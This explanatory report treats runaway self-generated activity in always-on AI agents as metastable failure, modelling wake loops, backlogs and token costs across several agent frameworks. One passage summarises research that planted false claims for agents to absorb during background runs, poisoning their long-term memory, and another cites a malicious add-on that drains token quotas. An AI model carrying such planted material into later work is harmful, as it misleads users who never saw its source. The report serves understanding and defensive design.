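# Runaway self-generated activity in always-on AI agents, viewed as metastable failure

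## What always-on agents and metastable failures are

An always-on agent is a program, built around a large language model, that persists between requests, keeps a memory, uses software tools and can start work without a message from a person. A metastable failure is a breakdown of a computer system that continues after its trigger is gone because a feedback loop inside the system sustains it. Engineers who run large cloud services developed the idea for servers and databases some years before companies sold always-on agents to the public. The idea may also apply to these agents, because an agent can finish one job and leave behind a timer, a task or a message that starts the next.

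### Agents that persist between requests

With most assistants built on language models, a person writes a message, a program passes it to the model, the model returns text, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. Each request to the model is known as a model call. Models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Everything the model takes into account in one call, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, must fit inside its context window, which is a fixed maximum number of tokens.

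An agent is a language model that can use tools. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model reads the context window and emits a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like search the web or edit a file. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads the context again. This repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. An ordinary agent starts the loop only when a person sends a message, though one message may lead to dozens of model calls.

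An always-on agent can start working without a user's prompt. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (2026), the name describes only the user's experience, since the agent spends most of its time asleep and uses no tokens while it sleeps. A wake is any event that starts the agent working, and a run is the set of model calls and tool calls that follow, until the agent stops, stores what it needs and goes back to sleep. *Long-running agents*, the documentation from the hosting company Cloudflare, likewise defines an agent as a durable identity rather than a process that never ends. The cost of an always-on agent therefore depends on how often it wakes and how long each run lasts.

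Only what the program has stored carries over from one run to the next. When a transcript grows too long for the context window, the software condenses the older messages and removes the originals from the window. In its hosted agents, Anthropic keeps the full record in a log outside the window, and the model can fetch earlier parts of it. If nothing in storage shows that a task came from the agent's own earlier run, the model may be unable to tell it from a task that a person set.

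External work occurs when people or outside systems wake the agent, such as through a user's message or an incoming email. Self-generated work occurs when the agent's own earlier runs wake it, for instance by setting a reminder or starting a background job whose result later arrives as a new event. Some agents also wake on a fixed clock. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default, as *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports from the framework's source code.

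These agents are no longer a hobbyist's product. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", which its *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents. Only subscribers to its Pro plan could use them at first, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman gave the feature's heavy use of compute as one reason. On 2 December, the company extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists them as enabled by default for enterprise customers. A dot can keep working on a project between conversations, when its user may not be watching.

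### A failure that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) sets out the framework that later work builds on, using examples from years of operating large systems. In its retry example, a web application sends 280 queries a second to a database that can serve 300. If an answer does not come in time, the application stops waiting and sends the query once more. On an ordinary day this rule only helps, because it hides the occasional lost query from the user.

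Then something briefly stalls the database. Suppose the stall lasts ten seconds and the application waits one second for each answer. When the stall ends, at least 2,800 queries are waiting, and the database needs more than nine seconds to work through them. The application has already given up on most of these and sent them again. New queries join the end of the queue and wait too long as well, so the application sends them twice too. The database now receives 560 queries a second but can serve only 300, so its queue grows, its answers keep coming late, and the application keeps retrying. The overload continues after the stall, even though users are still asking for only 280 queries a second. Without the retries, the spare capacity of 20 queries a second would have cleared the 2,800 in a little over two minutes.

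The stall is the trigger, meaning a temporary shock (such as a burst of load or a loss of capacity) that pushes a system into a bad state. The retries are the sustaining effect, the feedback loop that keeps the system there after the trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues treat the sustaining effect as the root cause because many triggers can lead to the same failure. Fixing only the cause of the stall leaves the system vulnerable to other triggers.

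Throughout the failure, the database completes 300 queries a second, its full capacity, but almost all of the answers go to an application that has stopped waiting for them. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes this condition as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." Engineers therefore distinguish throughput, the rate of all completed work, from goodput, the rate of useful completed work. In the example, throughput is at its maximum while goodput is close to zero, so a monitor that counts only completed work would show nothing wrong.

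The framework has three states, and the same database can be in any of them:

| State | New queries per second | What happens after a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Under 150 | Even if the application retries every query, the load stays under 300, and the queue drains |
| Vulnerable | Between 150 and 300 | Normal service, until a large enough trigger starts the retry loop |
| Metastable failure | 280, which retries turn into 560 | The overload persists although the stall has ended |

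The boundary is 150 queries per second because the capacity is 300 and a single retry per query can at most double the load. To recover, operators can turn users away until fewer than 150 new queries arrive each second, which means refusing almost half of the traffic that the database handled an hour earlier. Or they can switch off retries, which brings the load back down to 280, below the capacity of 300.

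Operators could avoid the danger by staying in the stable state, but they choose not to because it wastes machines. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cache, a fast store of recent answers placed in front of a database. If the cache answers 90% of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that takes 3,000. The service needs only a tenth of the database capacity it would need without the cache, but it is vulnerable because a cache failure would send the database up to ten times the load it can handle. The failure can then sustain itself without retries. The overloaded database answers too late, its late answers never reach the cache, and the empty cache keeps sending the full load to the database.

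A sustaining effect can work by lowering capacity as well as by adding load. Huang and colleagues describe a case at Twitter in which a peak load test on a busy day lengthened the queues in a core service. The longer queues filled the memory, so the software spent more time reclaiming it (garbage collection), which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queues further. Jobs began to fail, and the success rate stopped falling only after engineers had shed enough load.

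Bronson and colleagues had classed systems as either stable or vulnerable, but Huang and colleagues found in their experiments that vulnerability comes in degrees. A system enters metastable failure more easily if it has little spare capacity or if its feedback loop multiplies work strongly. The length of the trigger also matters, because retries begin only after the first timeouts and then build up. Engineers who end the trigger quickly may stop the loop from becoming self-sustaining.

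### The record of incidents

Bronson and colleagues had said that metastable failures were common, but gave no data on how often they occurred. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for them. Most of the reports came from large cloud providers, which have to explain outages to their paying customers, and the rest came from smaller companies and collections of post-mortems. In each report they looked for a temporary trigger, work that multiplied or sustained itself after the trigger, and certain kinds of repair. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. By their count, metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages at AWS in the preceding decade.

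Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. Huang and colleagues list eleven such incidents, and their table gives retries as the sustaining effect in a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021, which disrupted airlines and home appliances. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or a latent bug, and around 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by load shedding (refusing or dropping some work so that the rest can finish). In other cases, they rebooted servers to empty the queues, added capacity or changed a policy.

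Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, making up 35% of the incidents with a known duration. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. Huang and colleagues give the shortest as an hour and a half, but their table includes two shorter ones, one of them about ten minutes long. That ten-minute incident, in a Cassandra database cluster, is a doubtful example of metastable failure. The cluster was running at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered on its own once the trigger was gone, so by the survey's definition it was in the stable state.

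The survey shows that metastable failures happen in many organisations and can be severe, but not how often they happen. Companies mainly publish reports on bad outages, and the reports often contain so little detail that Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The share of cases involving load shedding needs particular care, because they treated heavy load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure when they chose the cases. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare among failures but "a surprisingly common culprit" in widely reported cloud outages, which is a fair summary.

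Brooker recommended the 2021 paper to anyone who builds large systems, and his one criticism was that it overstated how new its subject was. He pointed out that people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of such problems, and that he had given a talk on part of the topic in 2019 under the name bistability. He is right about the history. Huang and colleagues concede that the phenomenon is old and list some of the names practitioners had given it, including retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. The 2021 framework added a single description that fits all of these. Control theory already has mathematics for systems that feed back on themselves, and Brooker would like engineers to learn it.

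### Overload, endless loops and the question for agents

Ordinary overload looks much like a metastable failure from outside. In ordinary overload, too much work arrives and the system slows down, then recovers when the load returns to its usual level. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with a metastable failure, in which throughput stays low after the shock has gone. Load shedding can end both, but to end a metastable failure, operators have to reduce the load well below a level that the system used to handle easily.

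Unlike a metastable failure, a plain infinite loop needs no trigger. A program that can never meet its stopping condition will run forever from the first time it enters the loop, whatever the load. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a metastable failure occurs only after a trigger big enough to overload the system. The same code under the same demand can be healthy or broken, depending on what happened to it earlier. This makes metastable failures hard to catch in testing, where that trigger may never occur.

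An always-on agent's own wakes might act as a sustaining effect. Huang and colleagues distinguish the load that clients send from the load that the system adds, for example through retries. For an agent, the first would be external work and the second self-generated work. Imagine an agent that answers a company's email and loses access to the customer database for ten minutes. Each failed run sets a reminder to try again and files a task to find out what went wrong. When the database returns, the reminders and tasks compete with new email for a limited number of runs. If the backlog (the wakes, tasks and requests waiting for attention) drains, the episode was ordinary overload. If late runs miss their deadlines and each missed deadline produces more reminders, so that the backlog never drains, it was a metastable failure. If the agent sets two new reminders in every run even when nothing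 has gone wrong, it has an endless loop that the outage did not cause.

The direct experimental evidence of metastability comes from servers, including the kind that agents call, so applying it to an agent's wakes is partly an analogy. In Bronson and colleagues' example, the code fixes the number of retries at one, so the load can at most double. In an agent, however, the model may decide how many follow-up tasks to create after a failure, and that number has no limit unless the surrounding software sets one.

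## How timers, proposals and tool results wake an agent

An agent's activity can sustain itself only if its runs cause further wakes or leave more work for later runs. A clock, a finished background command or an incoming message can start a run. A task that an earlier run wrote down doesn't start a run by itself, but the next run may pick it up. These paths differ in how much new work one run can add, and in whether software limits that amount or the model decides it.

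### A heartbeat from start to finish

OpenClaw's regular background check is called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a timer in the original design started a run every 30 minutes, or every hour for agents that used an Anthropic login. The timer sent a fixed prompt into the agent's main session, the stored conversation where the user also chats with the agent. The owner could list things to check in a file named HEARTBEAT.md.

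A heartbeat run can do much the same things as any other run, including reading email, searching the web, editing files, starting commands and messaging the user. As *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* points out, the agent's file-editing tools could also change HEARTBEAT.md, so one run could change what later runs would do. If nothing needed attention, the model replied HEARTBEAT_OK and the software withheld the message from the user. In a later version, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software looks for HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of a reply and drops the reply if no more than 300 other characters remain. A heartbeat with nothing to report therefore still takes a full run, but the user doesn't see it.

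OpenClaw replaced most of these parts during 2026 but kept the half-hourly check. The release described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* moved the checklist into a database, and the software stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, new installations get an ordinary scheduled job, "Proactive check", which by default still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation. The job waits until the agent is idle. The silent reply is now NO_REPLY. If the checklist is empty, the software skips the run, which avoids a model call, but it still runs the job if there is no checklist.

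A 30-minute timer produces at most 48 wakes a day, whatever happens in the runs. Before the heartbeat was retired, OpenClaw stopped ordinary heartbeat runs after ten minutes by default, so they could fill no more than eight hours a day. Activity can grow only through what a run leaves behind, such as a longer checklist, a new scheduled job or a command still running in the background.

### Background material in the user's conversation

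The heartbeat shares the user's session, so whatever a run reads becomes part of the conversation that the user later continues. The model receives the heartbeat prompt as if it were a message from the user. The chat window shows neither this prompt nor the tool results, but when the user next asks a question, the model may still have the emails or web pages from the background run in its context window. If the conversation grows too long, the software summarizes it, and the summary can keep this material. The agent may also save it to long-term memory files, which later sessions load.

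*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* tested this path on the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. The researchers planted false claims in a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where agents would find them during heartbeats. They then gave the agents tasks in software security, finance and academic referencing. The false claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. Routine saving moved the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and they affected behaviour in later sessions at rates of up to 76%. Some of the claims still reached later sessions in a more realistic test, where the false posts were diluted among ordinary ones and the software trimmed the context as usual.

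The experiments used misinformation, so applying their results to runaway activity is an inference. A half-finished plan or an error message from a background run would be in the same transcript, and the model might later act on it as something the user wanted. In February 2026, an OpenClaw contributor proposed deleting HEARTBEAT_OK exchanges from the transcript. This would remove runs that found nothing to report but keep those that found something, which are more likely to contain unfinished work.

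An owner can keep checks separate from the user's conversation by running each one in a fresh session. According to OpenClaw, this also cuts the context from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000 per run. The shared session remains the default because a check often depends on what the user has been discussing. The later heartbeat deliberately carried some silent results into the user's next turn. To reduce the risk of stale work, its default prompt included an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats.

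### Fixed timers and timers that the agent sets

OpenClaw also has scheduled jobs, called cron jobs after the Unix program that runs commands at set times. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes two main ways to run one. The scheduler can place an event in the main session for the next heartbeat to handle, or it can start a separate run. A separate run in an "isolated" session begins with a fresh transcript each time. It receives the job's instructions but not the user's conversation, and by default it posts the result to a chat. The job's stored notes can still carry information to the next run.

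If a person sets a job to run every hour, it wakes the agent 24 times a day. A badly written job can waste money for months, but it keeps waking the agent at the same rate unless the software lets the agent choose its next wake time.

OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* explains that during a run, the model may propose the time of its next check, and the software adjusts the proposal to fit limits the owner has set. If the run fails, the software discards the proposal. In a chat, the owner can start such a job with the command /loop, and the model then picks a wait of between one minute and one hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command with the same name and the same range. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the intended pattern as short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. The range allows between 24 and 1,440 wakes a day,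 or fewer once the time taken by the runs is counted.

A self-paced loop can speed up, but it cannot branch, because each run sets only one next wake. In Claude Code, the model can stop the loop once the task is complete. If a run neither stops the loop nor schedules the next wake, the software schedules one more run about 20 minutes later. The loop ends unless that run schedules another. Any loop still going after seven days expires.

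A run can branch if it is able to create separate jobs. If a run sets two reminders, and each reminder starts a run that sets two more, the number of runs doubles every round. Nous Research removes the scheduling tools from scheduled runs in its open-source Hermes Agent, saying this is to prevent "runaway scheduling loops". Runs in ordinary conversations can still schedule jobs. Claude Code instead allows up to 50 scheduled tasks per session. Tasks can still branch until they reach that limit, and the cap does not restrict how often each task runs.

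Letta's *Schedules* likewise lets users ask an agent to schedule its own tasks. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of Letta Code, Letta's program for running agents with lasting memory. One of the program's tools saves a prompt to storage, and a scheduler later starts a run with that prompt. The agent's instructions also require it to schedule a wake for any commitment it cannot finish in the current turn. This makes the agent more likely to keep its commitments, but if many tasks fail at once, an agent that follows the instruction will schedule a wake for each.

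### When a run outlasts its interval

Suppose a timer fires every 30 minutes and each run takes 40 minutes. A scheduler that saved every missed wake would receive 48 wakes a day but complete only 36 runs, so the backlog would grow by 12 wakes a day without any trigger and would never drain.

The products avoid a backlog by merging or skipping missed wakes. In Claude Code, a task that comes due during a long run fires once when the agent becomes idle, however many intervals have passed. Hermes Agent does the same with its heartbeat, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, and restarts the timer each time it fires. Under this rule, the 40-minute job would run 36 times a day with no pause between runs. Hermes Agent handles queued user messages before the heartbeat, so repeated runs do not delay them indefinitely. OpenClaw's later heartbeat skipped a plain check if the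 agent was busy and waited for the next regular time. The same job would then start once an hour, or 24 times a day, and leave the agent free for 20 minutes in each hour.

According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, when a run of any other scheduled job cannot start, it keeps its place and tries again after 30 seconds. The wait doubles with each attempt, up to five minutes. OpenClaw stops a separate agent run after 60 minutes by default, and it runs up to eight jobs at once, or up to 16 if enough memory is free. Jobs that wait for the whole agent to be idle, such as the Proactive check, can wait indefinitely, so a runaway agent could delay its own regular check for as long as it stayed busy.

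Timers can also coincide across many agents. People often schedule jobs on the hour, so thousands of agents may call the same server within seconds. OpenClaw spreads recurring on-the-hour jobs over as much as five minutes, and Claude Code delays recurring tasks by up to 30 minutes, or by half the interval for tasks that run more often than hourly. Without this spreading, the burst could trigger a server failure.

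### Tasks that an agent leaves for itself

A proposal is a task that one run writes down for a later run. The agent may put it in a checklist, a memory file or the conversation. When the agent next wakes, the software loads that text into the context window and the model decides whether to act on it. Proposals give each run more to do without changing how often the timer fires.

During a heartbeat, an OpenClaw agent could replace the whole text of its database checklist, up to 256 kibibytes, and the next heartbeat would receive the new version. If each run finished one task and added two, the list would grow, but monitoring only the number of wakes wouldn't reveal this because it would stay at 48 a day. The runs would get longer until they reached their time limit, and after that the backlog would build up in the list.

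OpenClaw has removed several ways for a written task to create a new timer. Tasks in HEARTBEAT.md could once set their own intervals, but the software no longer treats such text as a schedule. The developers also removed an experiment that, as OpenClaw describes it, extracted follow-ups from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat. An agent that notices the same request several times can now offer to make it a scheduled job. OpenClaw instructs the model to restate the task and schedule in plain words and create the job only after the user agrees, but it enforces only tool permissions and approvals.

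Prompts also affect how readily an idle agent finds work. In Hermes Agent's heartbeat prompt, the model is instructed to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Claude Code has a built-in prompt for loops that the user starts without instructions. With this prompt, the model is meant to continue unfinished work, then look after the current code changes, and then do clean-up such as bug hunts if nothing else is pending. A large program nearly always has another bug to look for, so an idle agent can usually find work in the clean-up step. Anthropic rules out new initiatives beyond this list and allows irreversible actions only where they continue something already authorised.

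A user's refusal can reduce later proposals. Leon, an open-source assistant that Feng and colleagues studied, derives suggestions from its memory of the user. When the user answers one, a model judges whether the answer was a refusal. If so, the program offers similar suggestions less often and waits longer between suggestions. Code enforces this cooldown, but the model's judgment triggers it, so misreading a reply like "maybe later" can suppress a welcome suggestion or fail to suppress an unwanted one.

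Pulse, a companion program in the same study, has a weaker check on self-generated activity. Its heartbeat lets the model choose to explore, do creative work, contact the user or rest. Even when the model chooses rest, the program saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later heartbeats, so resting still adds to what the model reads.

### Results and messages that start new runs

A tool result that arrives during a run continues the loop without waking the agent again. But if a command left running in the background finishes after the run has ended, the software wakes the agent with the result. If the agent responds by starting another such command, the cycle repeats without a timer. If it starts several, each may wake it later.

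Moltis, another program for running personal agents, has a guard against this cycle. When a background command ends, Moltis queues a notice with the command's name, its exit code and a short preview of the output, and wakes the heartbeat if it is idle. A cooldown, five minutes by default, stops a heartbeat that runs commands from immediately waking itself again. The default allows about 12 such wakes an hour. The queue holds 20 events, and when it is full, Moltis silently drops new ones, so an agent could miss the notice it was waiting for.

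OpenClaw's later heartbeat kept event-driven runs at least 30 seconds apart and also held back new runs after five starts within a minute. At most three starts fit into a minute when they are 30 seconds apart, so the second limit could matter only for starts that bypassed the first. By then, notices from commands on the main computer went through the ordinary message queue, outside the heartbeat's settings. These notices wait until the session is free, and the follow-up run has the ordinary time limit, which is 48 hours by default. An owner worried about a command loop can turn the notices off. Separate scheduled runs are stricter, because a background command that finishes after the run has ended does not start another run.

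Software can also watch for a change and wake the agent when it happens. In OpenClaw, a job can wait for a command to exit, follow the output of a long-running program or run a small script that checks a condition. The script makes no model call when it finds nothing new. OpenClaw's example follows an application's log file and wakes the agent whenever a line contains the word "ERROR". If the agent's attempted fix writes another such line to the log, the agent wakes itself. OpenClaw waits at least 30 seconds between these wakes and merges lines that arrive in the meantime, so the log can wake the agent at most 2,880 times a day.

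A condition script can also fire repeatedly when the runs it starts fail. After a failed run, OpenClaw keeps the old record of what the script last found, so the next check may detect the same change and start another run. During an outage, this would act much like the retries in the database example. OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs, which eventually ends this loop. But any successful run resets the count, so the limit would not stop the log-file loop if the agent completed each run without an error of its own.

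Finally, messages from people and outside services can wake an agent. These include a user's request, an email or a notice that a code repository has changed. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* covers agents that start in the company's cloud on a schedule, when another program calls them or when an event occurs on the code-hosting service GitHub. A message may look like external work even when the agent caused it. If an agent sends an email and an automatic reply wakes it, the wake is self-generated work, although the reply came from someone else's server. An agent that both reacts to repository comments and writes them could wake itself in the same way, unless the software filters out the agent's own comments.

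Replies from other agents raise the same problem, since each agent receives the other's message as a new event. OpenClaw collects notices about the state of other sessions for up to 20 seconds and handles them in a single run, so an agent following ten sessions that all finish together can wake once instead of ten times. Collecting notices does not stop two agents from answering each other indefinitely, because each new reply can start another run after the last one ends.

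### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Feng and colleagues compared the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects. In some, the program itself blocks an action. The assistant Sentient, for example, holds notifications during quiet hours whatever the model proposes. In others, the limit is only an instruction. In GAIA, another assistant, a background run that has become unnecessary is instructed to stop without notifying the user, but the code doesn't enforce this. The add-on dylan-heartbeat also leaves the decision to the model. It sends the model's message to the user's phone unless the model writes a marker for no action, much as OpenClaw's heartbeat delivers a reply unless it contains the silent marker.

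The researchers read the code without running the programs, so they can show which limits the software can enforce but not how often models break limits set only in prompts. The distinction still matters for runaway activity because a 30-second minimum enforced in code holds even when the model's judgement fails, while an instruction not to invent work may fail with it. Software enforces the limits in the table, except where the table names a prompt.

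| Path | What causes the run or its work | Default limit | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | The clock | OpenClaw's regular check: every 30 minutes. Claude Code's recurring tasks: at most once a minute, expiring after seven days | None through the timer itself, but a run can leave tasks, jobs or commands |
| Self-paced timer | The previous run chose the time | One minute to one hour in the /loop commands of OpenClaw and Claude Code | The loop speeds up but does not branch |
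| Jobs that the agent creates | An earlier run scheduled them | Claude Code: 50 tasks per session. Hermes Agent: scheduled runs cannot create jobs | One run creates several jobs, which may create more |
| Proposals | A later run reads a stored task | OpenClaw's later heartbeat: a 256-kibibyte checklist. Hermes Agent: a prompt not to invent work | The list grows and runs lengthen |
| Finished background commands | A command from an earlier run ends | Moltis: a five-minute cooldown. OpenClaw: no wake after a separate scheduled run has ended | The new run starts further commands |
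| Watched output and conditions | New output or a changed condition | OpenClaw: at least 30 seconds apart | The run changes what the software is watching, or fails and leaves the condition in place |
| Messages | A person, an outside service or another agent | OpenClaw: notices about other sessions merge for up to 20 seconds | The agent's own message brings a reply that wakes it |

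## When self-generated work sustains itself

An agent can wake itself dozens of times a day and still keep up with its work. Whether its activity dies down or builds up depends on its spare capacity and its gain, the average number of further wakes that one run causes. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the two interact. The model is original to this report, and nobody has fitted it to a real agent.

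### One agent and one backlog

Suppose that λ external wakes arrive each hour, the agent can complete c runs an hour, and each run causes m further wakes on average. While there is a backlog B, the agent is always busy, so it takes c wakes an hour off the backlog and adds cm new ones. The backlog therefore changes at the rate

dB/dt = λ + cm − c = λ − c(1 − m).

If the agent has spare capacity and m is below 1, no lasting backlog forms. An external wake causes one run, that run causes m more on average, those cause m² more, and so on. Each external wake therefore leads to an average of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) runs in total, which is about 1.7 when the gain m is 0.4 and 5 when it is 0.8.

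Suppose an agent receives 6 external wakes an hour and can complete 20 runs an hour. At a gain of 0.4, it needs 10 runs an hour to keep up, half its capacity. If it has a backlog, it works at full capacity and its 20 runs cause 8 further wakes. Adding the 6 external wakes gives 14 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 6 an hour. At a gain of 0.8, it would need 30 runs an hour to keep up. The 20 it can complete cause 16 further wakes, for a total of 22 an hour, so the backlog grows by 2 an hour. The threshold is a gain of 0.7, where self-generated work takes up the 14 runs an hour that external work leaves free. The agent can therefore fall behind permanently even though each run causes less than one further wake on average.

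Statisticians use the same arithmetic for Hawkes processes, which model events that make further events more likely, and call the gain the branching ratio. In *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), which concerns pain events in sickle cell disease, the average rate of events equals the outside rate plus the branching ratio times the average rate. The average therefore grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) adds that the branching ratio is the share of events that earlier events caused. For an agent with spare capacity, a gain of 0.4 means four in ten runs are self-generated.

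### A short burst with a lasting effect

If the gain and the capacity never change, a burst of work does no lasting harm. At a gain of 0.4, the backlog drains after the burst, and at 0.8, it was already growing before the burst.

Now suppose the gain is normally 0.4 but rises to 0.8 when more than ten stale wakes are waiting. This could happen if late runs miss their deadlines and the agent responds with reminders, apologies and checks on what went wrong. For simplicity, every waiting wake counts as stale.

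A burst of nine extra wakes drains in an hour and a half. A burst of 12 takes the agent past the threshold, and the backlog then grows by 2 an hour. Nine hours later, 30 wakes are waiting, although external work has arrived at its usual rate since the burst. Each new wake waits an hour and a half. The agent is running at its full capacity of 20 runs an hour, twice its earlier rate, but if it handles wakes in order of arrival, only 6 in every 22 runs are external. It completes about 5.5 external jobs an hour, down from 6 before the burst.

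The burst is the trigger, and the higher gain is the sustaining effect. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar balance of arrivals and completions to model the servers that agents call.

With 30 wakes waiting, operators could refuse all external work. The backlog would then fall by 4 an hour and reach 10 after five hours, when the gain would drop back to 0.4. Refusing a third of the external work would only stop the backlog from growing. If operators instead stopped the agent from creating the extra follow-ups, the gain would return to 0.4 at once, and the whole backlog would also clear in five hours, without refusing any external work. They could also discard 20 of the waiting wakes, if they knew which ones were safe to lose.

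Refusing external work no longer shrinks the backlog once the gain reaches 1. With no external work, the equation becomes dB/dt = c(m − 1). At a gain of 1, each run replaces the wake it used up, so the backlog stays constant. At 1.2, the backlog grows by 4 wakes an hour. Operators then have to lower the gain, delete the waiting wakes or stop the agent. Deleting the wakes helps only briefly if the gain stays above 1, because the next external wake can start the growth again.

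A short test can miss such a gain because m is an average. If the number of further wakes each wake causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.2, a chain started by one wake dies out about 69% of the time. With ten wakes waiting, the chance that all ten chains die out is about 2%. A developer who tests the agent on one message at a time will therefore probably see it stop normally.

### Two paths that feed each other

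Agents wake themselves in several ways, and a run of one kind can cause wakes of another. Suppose an agent has two paths, reminders that it sets and background commands whose results wake it. Each column shows the average number of further wakes that one run causes:

| Further wakes | From a reminder's run | From a command result's run |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Command results | 0.8 | 0.1 |

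Neither path can sustain itself alone. A developer who tested reminders with commands switched off would see 1.25 runs per reminder, and one who tested commands with reminders switched off would see 1.1 runs per result. Each column adds up to 1, so with both switched on, every run causes one further wake on average, and the average level of activity never falls.

When there are several paths, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix replaces the gain. The number of wakes changes by this factor each round once the mix of paths has settled. Here the factor is exactly 1. *HawkesRank* (2026) ranks items such as web pages by importance using a matrix of this kind, with one branching ratio for each pair of event types.

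The matrix also helps show which link to weaken. If runs that handle command results set fewer reminders, so that 0.9 falls to 0.4, the largest eigenvalue drops to about 0.72. A reminder then leads to 4.25 runs in all and a command result to 3. Forbidding reminder runs to set further reminders would help less, lowering the eigenvalue only to 0.9. Hermes Agent has a rule of this type, which prevents scheduled runs from scheduling jobs. Such a rule breaks the direct loop but leaves any loop through another path intact.

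*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures in servers to a cycle of components that would each settle down alone but disturb one another when they try to recover. The paper calls this cycle a metastable fault. For example, a client that retries and a server that works through its queue each work reasonably on their own, but together they can keep an overload going. The fault leads to a failure only if the system also schedules its work so that the disturbances keep preventing recovery.

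### What limits an agent's capacity

A database's capacity is the number of queries it can serve each second. An agent has several limits, and the one it reaches first determines its capacity, c.

Language model providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given period. An agent that reaches this rate limit has to wait until the allowance refills, but one that has spent its monthly budget may be unable to do anything until the next month. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious add-on in OpenClaw that multiplied its token use by 2 to 16 times. They warn that such a drain can use up a quota and disrupt later, normal work. Self-generated work draws on the same quota and could have the same effect without an attacker.

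Typical costs are a poor guide to the budget an agent needs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% each cost at least $178.

Human attention can be the tightest limit. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, in a day of traffic from a deployed coding agent, the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. Sessions spent the rest of their time waiting, for example for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. If every run needs approval and a person can review 8 an hour, then c is 8, however fast the servers are. With 6 external wakes an hour, the threshold gain falls from 0.7 to 0.25.

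The context window is another limit. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which agents explore images to work out a location, 93 attempts ended because the accumulated history exceeded the provider's size limit. A growing history also makes each run more expensive long before it reaches that limit.

### How context growth raises the cost

A model call normally rereads the whole conversation. Suppose the conversation starts with L tokens and each turn, meaning one model call and whatever follows it, adds g tokens. The first turn reads L tokens, the second reads L + g, and the last of n turns reads L + (n − 1)g. Altogether the model reads

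nL + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) uses the same formula for agents that do not summarize old turns.

A day of half-hourly checks that each make one model call in the same conversation could have L = 20,000, g = 1,000 and n = 48. The starting text accounts for 960,000 tokens and the growing history for 1,128,000, a total of about 2.1 million. The next day's conversation starts at 68,000 tokens, so the same 48 checks use about 4.4 million, roughly twice as many. OpenClaw's heartbeat could lengthen the user's conversation in this way.

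Measurements fit the formula fairly well. For one model in *GeoGuesser Bench*, the median input rose from 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th. Assuming steady growth between those values, the formula gives about 674,000 tokens for 40 steps, and the median attempt used 649,000. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded added an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens in steps that lengthened the context, so 1,000 is a modest assumption. Forty-eight calls for a single request would be unusual but not extreme, because one request in ten led to at least 20 model calls after the first, and one in a hundred led to at least 86.

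Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text still cached from an earlier call. *The Harness Effect* (2026) argues that caching, summarizing and keeping bulky tool results out of the context can make the cost grow almost linearly. Even with the caching discount, rereading made up 59.5% of the cost in the *TraceLab* sessions.

Agents that wake at long intervals get less of this discount because providers clear old text from the cache. *TokTier* (2026) reanalyses the *TraceLab* data and finds that the cached share of the input averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous step, 58% after 15 to 60 minutes, and 17% after more than an hour. Summarizing shortened the context by more than 70% in 99% of cases in the production coding agent, but each summary took an average of 156 seconds and 176,000 input tokens.

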